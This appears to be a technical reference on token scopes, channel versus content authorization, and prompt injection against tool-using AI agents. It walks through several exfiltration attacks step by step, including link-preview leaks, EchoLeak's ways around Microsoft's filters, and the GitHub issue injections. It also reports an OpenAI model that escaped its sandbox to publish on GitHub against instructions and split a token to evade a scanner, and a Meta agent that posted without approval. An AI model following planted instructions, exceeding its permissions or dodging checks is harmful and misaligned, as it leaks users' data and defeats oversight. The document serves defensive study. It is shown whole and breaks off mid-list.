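# Content authorization and channel authorization for tool-using AI agents

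## What a token lets an agent do, and what it leaves open

An AI agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that carries out a task by calling tools that can, for example, search a mailbox, edit a file or post in a chat room. To act in someone's account on another service, the agent needs a credential that the service accepts, usually a token. A token is a string of characters that gives access to whoever presents it. Each token carries one or more scopes, which are labels for the kinds of operation it permits.

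Token scopes are coarse, so a posting scope lets an agent post but doesn't specify which messages its user wants posted. This rarely mattered much for ordinary software, because a programmer had decided in advance what the program would send. But a language model composes the message from whatever it has just read, and some of that text may come from people trying to control what the agent posts.

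A user might ask an agent to read a release-notes document and post a summary in the company's #releases channel, a chat room on the workplace chat service Slack. Before the summary appears, the agent has to obtain a token, the model has to propose a call, and Slack has to accept the call.

### From consent screen to token

Most large services issue tokens through OAuth, a standard for letting an application into an account without giving it the password. Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2025), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, describe its purpose as limited access to a protected resource, which the owner grants through an approval step. Slack's *Installing via OAuth authorization code flow* sets out the sequence:

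1. The application sends the user's browser to a Slack page, with the scopes it wants listed in the web address.
2. The user looks at the list and approves it.
3. Slack sends the browser back to the application with a temporary code, which lapses after ten minutes.
4. The application returns that code to Slack along with a secret of its own, and receives the token. A thief who had only the code could do nothing with it.

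The user decides once, at step 2, before the agent has read or written anything. That decision lasts, because Slack's tokens do not expire unless the developer opts into rotation. If the same user later approves the same app for file access, Slack adds that scope to the existing ones. Removing any scope requires revoking the whole token.

Many agents reach services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to tools. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth and makes some of its rules stricter. The agent's software must name the server for which it wants a token, and a server must reject any token issued for a different server, so a token for the company wiki does not work at the chat server. However, support for authorization is optional in MCP.

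### How a tool call reaches the service

An MCP server starts by giving the agent's software a list of tools. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each entry has a name, a description and a schema, which lists the arguments the tool takes and their types. The server may shorten the list to the tools that the token's scopes permit. The software shows the list to the model next to the user's request, and the model answers with a tool call: a tool's name and a value for each argument. For the release summary it might look like this (the names are invented):

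```json
{
  "name": "send_message",
  "arguments": {
    "channel": "#releases",
    "text": "Version 4.2 is out. It fixes the login bug and speeds up search."
  }
}
```

The model's tool call is only a proposal until the software around the model turns it into a request, attaches the token and sends it. The model does not need to see the token.

The Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that the software show the user the arguments before sending them, but developers can skip both steps. Developers also copy sample code, and in the sample app that Slack offers to people building agents, the call to OpenAI's model includes the user's token and a setting that turns approval off ("never").

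When the request arrives, the server checks the token, and it does so on every request. It answers an invalid or expired token with the error code 401. If the token is good but lacks a scope, the recommended answer is a 403 that names the missing scope, after which the agent's software can go back to the user and ask for more. The Model Context Protocol rules do let a server work out the required scopes from the arguments of the particular request, so a server could demand one scope for #releases and another for #general. What it then compares is still a set of labels. (OAuth also has an extension for structured permission requests, which can hold more detail than a label.)

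### What Slack's posting permission covers

Slack's permission for posting has the name `chat:write`. According to Slack's *chat:write scope*, it replaces two older scopes, one for posting as the app and one for posting on a user's behalf. The reference pages for those two, Slack's *chat:write:bot* and Slack's *chat:write:user*, list the same six operations:

- post a message
- post an "ephemeral" message, which only one person in the room sees
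- schedule a message for later
- edit a message
- delete a message
- delete a scheduled message

A user who thought they were only letting an agent post may be surprised that it can also delete. According to Slack's *Legacy OAuth scopes*, a scope names a kind of object and then a class of action, and the "write" class includes creating, editing and deleting.

Where an agent can post in Slack depends on the kind of token it uses. An app that posts under its own identity generally has to be a member of the channel, but the separate `chat:write.public` scope lets it post in public channels it hasn't joined. Slack's own MCP server uses the user's token instead. It needs only the `chat:write` scope to send a message, and Slack says it can send to any type of conversation.

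Narrower grants are possible. Slack's `incoming-webhook` scope lets an app post to a single channel. Slack also tried a type of app, since deprecated, whose tokens limited scopes to particular places. For those apps, Slack's *The right chat:write for workspace token apps* (2018) defined `chat:write` as the ability to post in the channels and contexts granted. Slack's *OAuth flow changes for workspace token preview apps* (2018) describes a case where the user approved that scope and the grant covered one public channel. A developer today can approximate this limit by adding a bot only to #releases, but the bot can also open a direct conversation with a colleague by giving that person's ID in place of a channel.

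None of these variants limits what the text can say. Slack's *chat.postMessage method* lists the errors that posting can produce, which are a good guide to what Slack checks. Slack refuses a message if the token is invalid, expired or lacks a required scope, if the channel is missing, archived or read-only, or if the poster is not a member. It also refuses malformed layout blocks, empty messages and more than 100 attachments. It slows down an app that posts much faster than once a second in one channel, and it truncates anything over 40,000 characters. No listed error depends on what the words mean. The closest to a content check are three errors that depend on the type of item shared, for workspaces whose administrators have blocked the sharing of Slack files, canvases or lists in conversations with other organizations.

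The list covers only expected errors. A company can also put its own filter in front of Slack, which would add a check that the permission does not provide.

### Channel authorization and content authorization

*Channel authorization* is permission to use a channel, whatever the agent sends through it, as in "This agent may post in #releases". A channel here is any route to an effect, such as a chat service or one room in it. *Content authorization* is permission for a specific message or action, with its destination and content fixed or constrained. It can be exact, as in "This agent may post these two sentences in #releases, once", or looser, as in "a summary of this document, with no links".

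"Content authorization" and "channel authorization" are this reference's own names, and the pair does not seem to have an established use in the literature. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates syntactic validity, meaning that a call fits the tool's schema, from semantic authorization, meaning that the operation and the information in it are permissible for the task, purpose and destination. Semantic authorization is close to content authorization, but syntactic validity is weaker than channel authorization, since a perfectly formed call can still lack the required scope. A second contrast in the paper fits better. Ordinary tool permissions determine whether an agent may invoke a tool, but leave open which values may go into each argument.

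In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) write that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a specific request. They would therefore decide whether to authorize each tool call when the agent makes it. They acknowledge that none of the underlying principles is new.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

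The gap would matter less if agents only ever sent what their users had in mind. Sometimes they fail to by accident. The more worrying cause is prompt injection, text planted in material an agent reads that the model then follows as an instruction. (Many authors call this *indirect* prompt injection, to set it apart from an attack typed straight into the chat.)

When the agent opens the release notes, the document comes back as the result of a tool call, and the software adds it to the text that already holds the user's request. The model chooses its next call based on all of that text. Developers can mark which parts to trust, but, as Dong and colleagues put it, the model cannot reliably tell authoritative instructions from untrusted content. So a line in the release notes that reads like an order may change which tool the model picks or what it writes into the arguments. Anyone who can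 edit the document therefore gets some influence over an agent that holds the user's token, without needing a token themselves.

Computer security has long called a program in this position a confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy (1988), *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a story Hardy calls nearly true about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler was stored in a directory named SYSX, and the operators gave it permission to write files there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

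The compiler had worked as intended, and no single line of its code was wrong. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, with no way to specify which to use for a given file. He considers the obvious patches and finds them inadequate. If the compiler refuses the name of the billing file, other sensitive files remain exposed. If it refuses everything in SYSX, some legitimate requests fail. His remedy is the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use only that authority to write there.

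A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to use it for them. Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a variant in which untrusted content gains the human user's authority. The match is good, with one difference. In Hardy's story, the damage came entirely from where the compiler wrote, which a capability controls, but an agent can write in the right place and still do harm through what it writes.

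### Three calls from one document

If someone has planted instructions in the release notes, the model might propose any of these calls instead of the accurate summary or in addition to it, depending on the instructions.

| Call | Token with only the chat scope | Token limited to posting in #releases |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Delete a file | Stops it | Stops it |
| (b) Post in another channel | Lets it through | Stops it |
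| (c) Post in #releases a message with a false notice or private data | Lets it through | Lets it through |

Call (a) fails because deleting files needs a file scope, which a chat-only token lacks. This protection lasts only while the token stays chat-only, which it may not, because Slack's scopes accumulate. The token also doesn't block an instruction to delete earlier *messages*, which falls within `chat:write`.

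In call (b), the agent uses the expected tool and changes only the destination, perhaps to a channel the attacker can read. This is almost the same as Hardy's problem, and limiting the token to #releases solves it as a capability would.

Call (c) uses the right tool and posts in the right channel, but its message can still do harm. It might tell everyone to "re-verify" their passwords at a link the attacker controls, under the name of a colleague or a bot they trust. Or it might include something confidential that the agent read earlier. The attacker may not have to be in the channel to collect that information. Slack unfurls links by default, meaning it fetches the linked page to show a preview, so a link to the attacker's server can carry private data in its address. The harmful message and the honest summary reach Slack as the same request, with a different string in the `text` field.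 Narrowing the token further doesn't help, because any token that permits the summary also permits the harmful message. Attacks of this kind have already appeared in deployed products.

Dong and colleagues tested how readily models disclose personal details in a case close to the private-data version of call (c). They gave five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models a harmless task, preparing a product offer, along with an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. A planted memo claimed that the tool required those details. The experiment used six levels of pressure in the memo and four levels of strictness in the privacy policy, for a total of 120 calls across the five configurations. The models copied protected details into the tool's arguments in half of the calls, with rates ranging from 20.8% to 75.0% across configurations. Disclosure fell from 66.7% under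 the weakest policy to 26.7% under the strongest. Under the strongest policy, the two DeepSeek configurations leaked nothing, while the three Claude configurations leaked details in 8 of 18 calls.

Those percentages are rough because the researchers made only one call per combination. The profiles were synthetic and the calls never left the researchers' machine, so the study doesn't show how often deployed agents leak. It is decent evidence for the narrower claim that telling the model what not to send can't reliably replace a check outside the model.

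### How researchers test defences

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, is commonly used to test such checks. It simulates settings such as an office suite, a bank and a Slack-like workspace, with fake data and working tools. Each attacked run pairs a legitimate user task with an attacker's goal and plants the attacker's text somewhere the agent will read it. A program then checks the run and the state of the simulated accounts to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. *Utility* is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes, which researchers measure both with and without an attack. Researchers need both numbers to judge a defence, since an agent that refuses every call has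 an attack success rate of zero but is useless. A low attack success rate may overstate how well a defence works if the planted texts are fixed in advance, because attackers who adapt to a defence can get past it, as work cited by Dong and colleagues has found. The scoring program can also count only goals that someone has written a test for, and a subtly false release summary in the right channel is much harder to test for than a post in the wrong channel.

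## Attacks that used only permissions the agent already had

In May 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told Anthropic about a leak in its Slack server for AI agents, which it had published as a reference example when it introduced the Model Context Protocol. An agent using the server could give private data to an outsider even if its only Slack permission was to post in one private channel.

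### How a link preview leaks data

*Security Advisory*, published on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, demonstrates the leak with a task much like the release summary. A user asks Anthropic's Claude Desktop app to read a document and post a summary for the team.

1. The agent reads the document. Someone has planted an instruction in it to look up the latest message in a different channel and add a link to the summary.
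2. The agent looks up that message, which it has permission to read.
3. The agent posts in a private channel where it has permission to post. The post includes a link to the attacker's server, and the end of the web address contains the text of the message from step 2.
4. Slack finds a link in the post and requests the page from the attacker's server so that it can show a preview.
5. The request contains the whole address, so the private message is now in the attacker's server log.

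The agent read one Slack channel and posted in another, both of which it was permitted to do. Slack's servers then sent the data out without using the agent's token and without anyone having to click anything.

Rehberger points out that the server can be restricted to posting in a single private channel, and that a company might then feel safe letting the agent post unsupervised. This restriction controls who sees the message in Slack, but it doesn't affect where Slack sends the address.

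A narrower permission to *read* would have helped more, since the agent can't leak a message it can't read. But Slack's scopes don't limit what an agent can read outside Slack. In Rehberger's other demonstration, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse a source file that contained instructions in invisible characters. The agent took an API key (a credential for another service) from a file on the developer's machine and posted it to Slack inside a link.

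The fix is two lines of code that tell Slack not to preview the links or media in an app's message. When Rehberger added those settings, the requests stopped. Nine months earlier, Willison (2024) had already passed on the same two settings, along with Rehberger's general warning about link previews, in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*.

Anthropic archived the server two days after Rehberger's report, and he couldn't tell whether the report was the reason. The archived server would not be patched, although people were downloading it more than 14,000 times a week. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025), the entry for the flaw in a Spanish vulnerability database, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10, while Rehberger scored it 7.5.

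PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes the same leak in OpenClaw, a popular agent that people can message through Telegram. With Telegram's default configuration, a planted instruction could make OpenClaw put private data into a link in its reply, and the link preview would send the data out. The data could escape even though the reply went to the agent's own user, which is about as narrow a destination as an agent can have. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also lists Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams as platforms at risk. OpenClaw users can turn off previews for Telegram too, but PromptArmor explains that clicking the link makes the same kind of request as the preview.

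### EchoLeak and later leaks from Microsoft's assistants

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files, internal sites and Teams chats. Only people inside the organization can use it. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim Labs, a security research group, got data out of it with an email from outside. Copilot only had to read and then show an answer, so it didn't need permission to send or post anything.

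The attack began with an email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot searched for relevant material and could pick up the attacker's email. To make this more likely, Aim Labs repeated the instructions in one long email under many headings, such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, so that some part of it would match a wide range of questions. The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information available to it and put that information in the address of an image. The employee's browser loads images automatically, so displaying the answer was enough to send the data.

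Microsoft had defences against several of these steps, and Aim Labs found a way around each:

- A filter was supposed to catch planted instructions. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the filter missed it.
- Copilot removed links to outside sites, but failed to recognise a less common way of writing them.
- The browser would load images only from an approved list of sites. One approved Teams service would fetch an outside page on request, and the data left through that.
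- Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have alerted the employee. The email told the model not to mention it.

Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text directs the model to trusted data. "Scope" here does not refer to token scopes. His analogy is essentially the confused deputy.

Ravia knows of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Giving Copilot access to less data would have reduced what it could leak, but the product's main purpose is to search across a company's documents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025 and Microsoft completed the patch in May. Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, and *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study of the flaw, records no use of it by real attackers.

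The patch closed that route, but eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes a later attack on the same product. The attack used links to legitimate Microsoft domains, which made it less likely to trigger security filters. Microsoft has also patched that flaw.

*Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) discusses a related flaw in Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that could email the user's own inbox without approval. These emails could leak data even though only the user received them, because they could contain images from outside websites. When the user opened an email, their software requested the image from the outside website, which also sent that website any data in the image's address. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create download links that already include the necessary authorization, so leaking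 one could give an attacker the file itself.

### From private repositories to public pages

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, so strangers can easily put text where an agent may read it.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on an agent with access to both public and private repositories. Invariant, a company that sells security tools for agents, connected Claude Desktop to a demonstration account through GitHub's MCP server. A researcher planted instructions in an issue on the public repository, and the user then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue, collected information from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository. Anyone could then read the user's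 salary, plan to move to South America and private project names.

The model was Claude 4 Opus, then very recent. By default, Claude Desktop asks users to confirm tool calls, but Invariant notes that many users choose to always allow them.

Unlike the Slack leak, this one could easily have been prevented with narrower permissions. An agent with access to only the public repository would have had no private data to reveal. Invariant recommends giving agents access only to the repositories they need, though it thinks fixed token permissions are often too rigid. Its own product offers a rule that blocks an agent from using a second repository in the same session. The rule would stop this attack, but it would also block legitimate tasks that need two repositories.

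Invariant found no bug in GitHub's server and concluded that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching the server. About a year later, GitHub had a similar problem with Agentic Workflows, which run an AI agent automatically when something happens in a repository. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) lists the permissions in the configuration that the security company Noma attacked. The agent started when someone assigned an issue, read the issue's title and text, and could post a comment in reply. It could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones. A planted issue was therefore enough to get private material into a public comment, and this time no user had to ask the agent anything.

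Noma named the flaw GitLost. *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* stresses that an attacker needs no coding skill or stolen credentials. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’: researchers tricked GitHub’s AI agent into leaking private repos* reports that GitHub had yet to document the problem and that the researchers say no code change can fix it. Their claim is about the model's openness to planted instructions. An organization can still prevent this particular leak by blocking workflows that answer public issues from reading private repositories.

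Some agents on GitHub can reveal the credentials they run with. SecurityWeek reports that researchers used a pull request's title to make Anthropic's automated security reviewer run commands, extract credentials and publish them among the security findings it normally posts.

### Emailed customer records and a drained wallet

Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (April 2026) covered two attacks that began with a form. Salesforce's Agentforce read a public form for potential customers, which accepted any text from people who hadn't logged in. Researchers put instructions in it, and the agent returned other potential customers' details by email. In Microsoft's case, text in a SharePoint form could trigger the agent's connected actions and send customer data to an address the attacker controlled. Both companies have patched their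 products.

Limiting the recipients would probably have stopped the Microsoft attack as described, because the data went to an address that should not have received it. But this limit is not enough on its own, because in the Copilot Cowork case the recipient was the right one.

In May 2026, an attack of this general kind took real money. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers posts on the social network X. Bankrbot, a separate cryptocurrency bot, creates a wallet for each X account that interacts with its platform and follows orders in that account's public posts. So anyone who could control what Grok posted could spend from Grok's wallet.

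CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* give roughly the same account of an attack on Grok's crypto wallet. The attacker first sent the wallet a digital membership pass, which CryptoSlate's review suggests expanded the wallet's transfer privileges. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it and pass it on. The translation was a payment order, and Bankrbot carried it out by transferring 3 billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the value at $150,000 to $200,000. Most of the funds were reportedly returned (*How one trader used morse code to trick Grok*).

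The attacker seems to have widened the agent's permissions before the theft, so this isn't a pure case of an agent using only the permissions it started with. But by the time of the transfer, the order came from the right account and the wallet's permissions allowed it. The basic mistake was to treat permission to write a public reply as permission to make a payment. A cap on transfers or a list of approved recipients would probably have stopped the theft without anyone having to train Grok to distrust Morse code.

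| Case | What the agent could do | Where the planted text entered | What left or changed | Would a narrower permission have stopped it? | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack MCP server, 2025 | Read private data and post in Slack | A document to summarise | A private message, through a link preview | A narrower posting permission, no. Less reading access would limit the loss | Anthropic archived the server without a patch |
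| EchoLeak, 2025 | Read an employee's mail, files and chats, and show an answer | An email from outside | Potentially anything Copilot had in its context | Only by giving Copilot less to read | Microsoft patched it |
| GitHub MCP server, 2025 | Read private repositories and write to a public one | A public issue | Private project names and personal details | Yes, access to the public repository alone | Invariant advised narrower access and said a server patch couldn't solve it |
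| GitLost, 2026 | Read an organization's repositories and comment in public | A public issue | Contents of a private repository | Yes, no access to private repositories | Noma says no code change can fix it |
| Microsoft SharePoint form, 2026 | Read customer data and send email | A form | Customer data | Probably, a fixed list of recipients | Microsoft patched it |
| Grok and Bankrbot, 2026 | Post replies that a bot treated as payment orders | A post on X | Cryptocurrency worth up to $200,000 | Probably, a transfer cap or approved recipients | Most of the funds reportedly came back |

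In these cases, limiting what an agent can read looks more dependable than limiting where it can send things. Limiting what it can read would have stopped both GitHub leaks and reduced the possible damage from the Slack leak and EchoLeak. Limiting where it can send things works when the attacker needs a new destination, but the Slack, OpenClaw and Cowork messages all went to approved destinations. Neither limit would stop a false notice in #releases.

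### Posting without permission when nobody is attacking

Even without an attacker, an agent can publish something its user didn't want. In March 2026, The Information reported that an engineer at Meta had used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, another employee then followed the advice, and for nearly two hours employees without the right clearance could access systems holding sensitive company and user data. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said nobody had misused user data.

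Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that the agent had done nothing except answer a question, and that the engineer who acted on the answer could have avoided the trouble by checking it. This is fair, but it also describes the problem with giving an agent permission to post. The agent evidently could post, and the harm came from what the post said and from a person who believed it.

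OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for results as a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions and published its method in the contest's public repository.

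In OpenAI's case, the model didn't have permission to reach GitHub. Its sandbox, the restricted environment in which it ran, was supposed to block outside access, and the model spent an hour finding a way through. The Meta case is therefore better evidence that an agent can misuse access it legitimately has. The contest's organisers weren't trying to trick anyone, so OpenAI's case shows that an honest document can pull an agent away from its user's instructions much as a planted one can.

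OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cited it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model. An unwanted public post may be impossible to take back even when its owner notices at once.

The same model also got around a check on content. A scanner had blocked one of its actions after detecting an authentication token, so the model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them when its program ran. The scanner checked for a complete token, so it did not detect the pieces. OpenAI paused internal access to the model after these incidents. It then trained the model to retain instructions better over long tasks and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. It has since restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention in the first several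 weeks.

### What the cases can't say about frequency

Most of the attacks were demonstrations by researchers, with no reported victims. These were the Slack server attack, EchoLeak, both GitHub leaks and the two form attacks. The Grok theft caused a known loss, though the funds were later returned. Meta's incident exposed data without any known misuse, and OpenAI's model disclosed a method that the company had meant to keep inside Slack.

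These cases don't show how often such attacks succeed. Researchers choose widely used products and keep trying until something works. Aim Labs first had a version of EchoLeak that needed the employee to click a link, then one that needed them to accept an invitation, and finally one that needed neither. Invariant's write-up shows a successful run but not how many attempts failed, and researchers rarely publish attacks that never work. Both Aim and Invariant also used their write-ups to promote products that they say protect against such attacks. That affects which leaks the public hears about, but it is no reason to doubt the leaks themselves, and Microsoft thought EchoLeak real enough to patch.

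The number of real attacks could also be much higher than the number of reports. A leak through a link preview leaves a normal-looking message and a routine request from Slack, which a company would have little reason to investigate. Even with a complete count of leaks, researchers couldn't tell what share of agents were affected without knowing how many had similar access, and weekly downloads of one server are a poor guide to that. To measure how often attacks succeed, researchers need tests such as AgentDojo, which also count failed attacks.

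## The view that agents need fewer and narrower permissions

Several of the leaks above happened because an agent could read something its task didn't require. One response is to keep the kinds of permissions that services already use, but grant agents fewer and narrower ones. An agent that summarises release notes could only read one document and post in one channel, and only for a few minutes. This is still channel authorization, because nothing checks what the agent writes.

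The case for this view is largely practical. Slack and GitHub already check requests against a token, so a company can narrow an agent's access now, without waiting for a new kind of check. The checks also don't depend on the model's judgement. A planted instruction may persuade the model to try to delete a file, but no wording in the release notes can add a file scope to the token. Wording can, however, get past products that try to recognise attacks. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that vendors advertise catching 95% of attacks. He considers that a failing grade in web security, since an attacker can keep trying until something gets through.

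Narrow permissions also limit the damage from causes nobody anticipated. An agent that can't read salary data can't leak it, whether by accident, through a link preview, or through a route nobody has discovered yet. Few people who want more elaborate checks would dispute this. The two sides disagree about how much harm an agent can still do once its permissions are as narrow as its task allows.

### Tokens for one task and one place

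One way to narrow a token is to make it expire. Slack tokens don't expire by default, so an agent that posted one summary in March may still be able to post in October. A token that lasts ten minutes gives a thief much less time to use it. But a short lifetime does little against text planted in the release notes, because the agent reads the notes and posts within the same ten minutes.

Short-lived tokens also work badly for some tasks. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes an agent that spends days or weeks setting up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits. A token tied to one login session would expire long before the agent finished. Another agent in the paper makes hundreds of calls in a few seconds to adjust an advertising budget, so it could do a lot of damage before even a short-lived token expired. South suggests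 limiting the number of operations as well as the time. For the release summary, the limit would be one post. The agent then couldn't post an honest summary followed by a false notice, although it could still post the false notice alone.

In OAuth, an agent's software can obtain a narrower token through a standard process called token exchange. It presents a broad token to the server that issues tokens and asks for a more limited one. Other token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let whoever holds a token add restrictions without contacting the issuer. This is useful when one agent gives part of its job to another. However, if the user later withdraws the first agent's access, there is no clear way to cancel the tokens it has already passed on.

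Companies can also limit an agent to one place when the service's own permissions are too broad, by putting a gateway between the agent and the service. SecureAuth's *Limit an agent to one Slack channel* explains how to do this with the company's own product. The Slack tools for reading and sending messages work in any channel the connected user can reach, so an administrator adds a condition on the channel. Adapted to the running example, with an invented channel ID, it would be:

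```
request.args.channel_id == "C_RELEASES"
```

The gateway allows a call only if this is true. The administrator must also leave out Slack's search tools, because searches return messages from other channels. The setup is easy to get wrong. The new rule restricts nothing if the company still has the default rule that allows everything, and an agent that was already connected keeps its old permissions until it reconnects. Once set up correctly, the rule stops call (b), the post in another channel, but not call (c), the harmful message in #releases.

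### Structured permission requests

RFC 9396, the OAuth extension for structured permission requests, lets an application ask for something more specific than a scope. The application sends a list called `authorization_details`. Each item has a type, and the type determines which other fields the item can contain. A request for the release summary might look like this:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
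    {
      "type": "chat_message",
      "actions": ["post"],
      "identifier": "#releases",
      "max_messages": 1,
      "links_allowed": false
    }
  ]
}
```

`actions` and `identifier` are common fields in the standard. The type and the last two fields are invented, and a chat service would have to define and enforce them. Slack's documented flow asks for scopes instead. If a service supported this request, the user could approve "one message in #releases, without links". That would prevent both the link-preview leak and a notice containing a phishing link.

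The ban on links is a limited form of content authorization. A service could go further and define a field for the message's exact text, but the agent would then have to write the message before asking for permission, and the permission would cover only that exact action.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, doubt that RFC 9396 can close the gap. It has no way to represent a task that spans several calls, so they expect users to end up confirming every step. Some values also aren't known when the user gives permission. If the user says "pay a quarter of my credit-card balance", the agent has to look up the balance first. A service could define a field for a maximum amount, but a $500 limit would let the agent pay $499 when the user meant $100.

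The first objection matters less for the release summary, which needs only one post. The second applies fully, because the text doesn't exist when the user asks for it, and a permission can't cap how misleading the text is the way it can cap an amount at $500.

### Replaying the same request with different tokens

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested how much task-specific tokens stop. A model may respond differently on each run, which can distort a comparison between tokens. If it tried to delete a file in the run with a broad token but only read the file in the run with a narrow one, the narrow token would look better than it was. Hagverdiyev therefore recorded each request once and submitted the identical request under four authorization conditions.

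The experiment used 128 handwritten scenarios, divided equally among files, calendars, email and payments. Each specified a user's task, the actions and resources it required, and a planted instruction. For example, a user might ask for a summary of `report.txt` while the planted text tells the agent to delete the file. Five small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, ran on local hardware and attempted each scenario ten times. A run went as follows:

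1. The model read the user's task and chose a call to fetch the material it needed.
2. The material came back with the planted instruction.
3. The model chose its next call, and the software froze the action, resource and arguments.
4. The software submitted the frozen call under each condition, restoring the simulated service to the same state each time.
5. If a condition refused the call, the model saw the refusal and made one more decision.

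The broad token was valid but didn't restrict actions or resources. The scoped token listed the actions and resources the task allowed. Another condition added proof that the sender held a secret key, which makes a stolen token useless by itself. The last condition sent the token's details and the request to Open Policy Agent, a separate policy program, which decided whether to allow the request.

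| Model | Valid choices after seeing the planted text | Out-of-scope choices | Executed with the broad token | Executed under any scoped condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 | 0 |
| Total | 6,374 | 2,054 | 1,649 | 0 |

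The models made an out-of-scope choice nearly a third of the time. The broad token let 1,649 of those 2,054 calls through, and the other 405 failed for other reasons. The three scoped conditions let none through and still allowed all 2,463 tool requests that were within scope.

Hagverdiyev expected the zero, since a correctly enforced limit should refuse whatever falls outside it. For the same reason, the secret key and the separate policy program could not improve on the ordinary scoped token. The result is useful because the protection didn't depend on which model was running. Gemma made more than five times as many out-of-scope choices as Qwen, and the scoped token blocked those of both models.

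The researcher supplied a reviewed list of permitted actions and resources for each scenario, so the experiment doesn't show that a user or a program could have produced the right list. It also checked only the action and the resource, so it wouldn't count call (c) as an out-of-scope choice, and its count of zero doesn't cover harmful messages sent to the right place.

In an earlier pilot, an agent caused harm within its authorized scope by making a legitimate payment twice. The token allowed both payments because it didn't record how many the user wanted. A limit on the number of operations could have stopped the duplicate, but it couldn't prevent one payment of the wrong amount.

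The models were also much weaker than those in current commercial agents, so their error rates are a poor guide to how those agents would behave. The containment result should carry over better, because the service applies the same check whichever model sends the request. But a more capable model may find a route that nobody thought to restrict, as OpenAI's model did when it got out of its sandbox.

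The evidence on what models did after a refusal is less clear. The proportion of refusals that led to a "safe continuation" ranged from 54% for Mistral with the ordinary scoped token to 100% for Qwen. But a continuation counted as safe if the model made no further tool call, even if it never finished the user's task. A small follow-up in AgentDojo did measure finished tasks. With planted text, the attacker's goal succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with the broad token and 0 of 24 with the scoped one. The agent completed the user's task in 5 runs with the broad token and 6 with the scoped one. This is weak evidence because the follow-up had only six tasks and one model, and in roughly a third of the runs the model never saw the planted text.

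### Working out the scope from the task

In practice, someone has to write a list like the one Hagverdiyev supplied, and few users would do it for every task. *AC4A* (2026) describes a prototype that infers the permissions from the user's request or the agent's plan. The user can see the active permissions and remove any of them. When the system refuses an action, it shows which permission is missing so that the user can add it. This is convenient when the user's task needs the action, but the system would suggest the same permission if planted text had prompted the action.

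Sharma and colleagues have the services derive the limits instead, through a system called PAuth. Suppose the user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit-card balance from their Chase account:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and both banks receive it.
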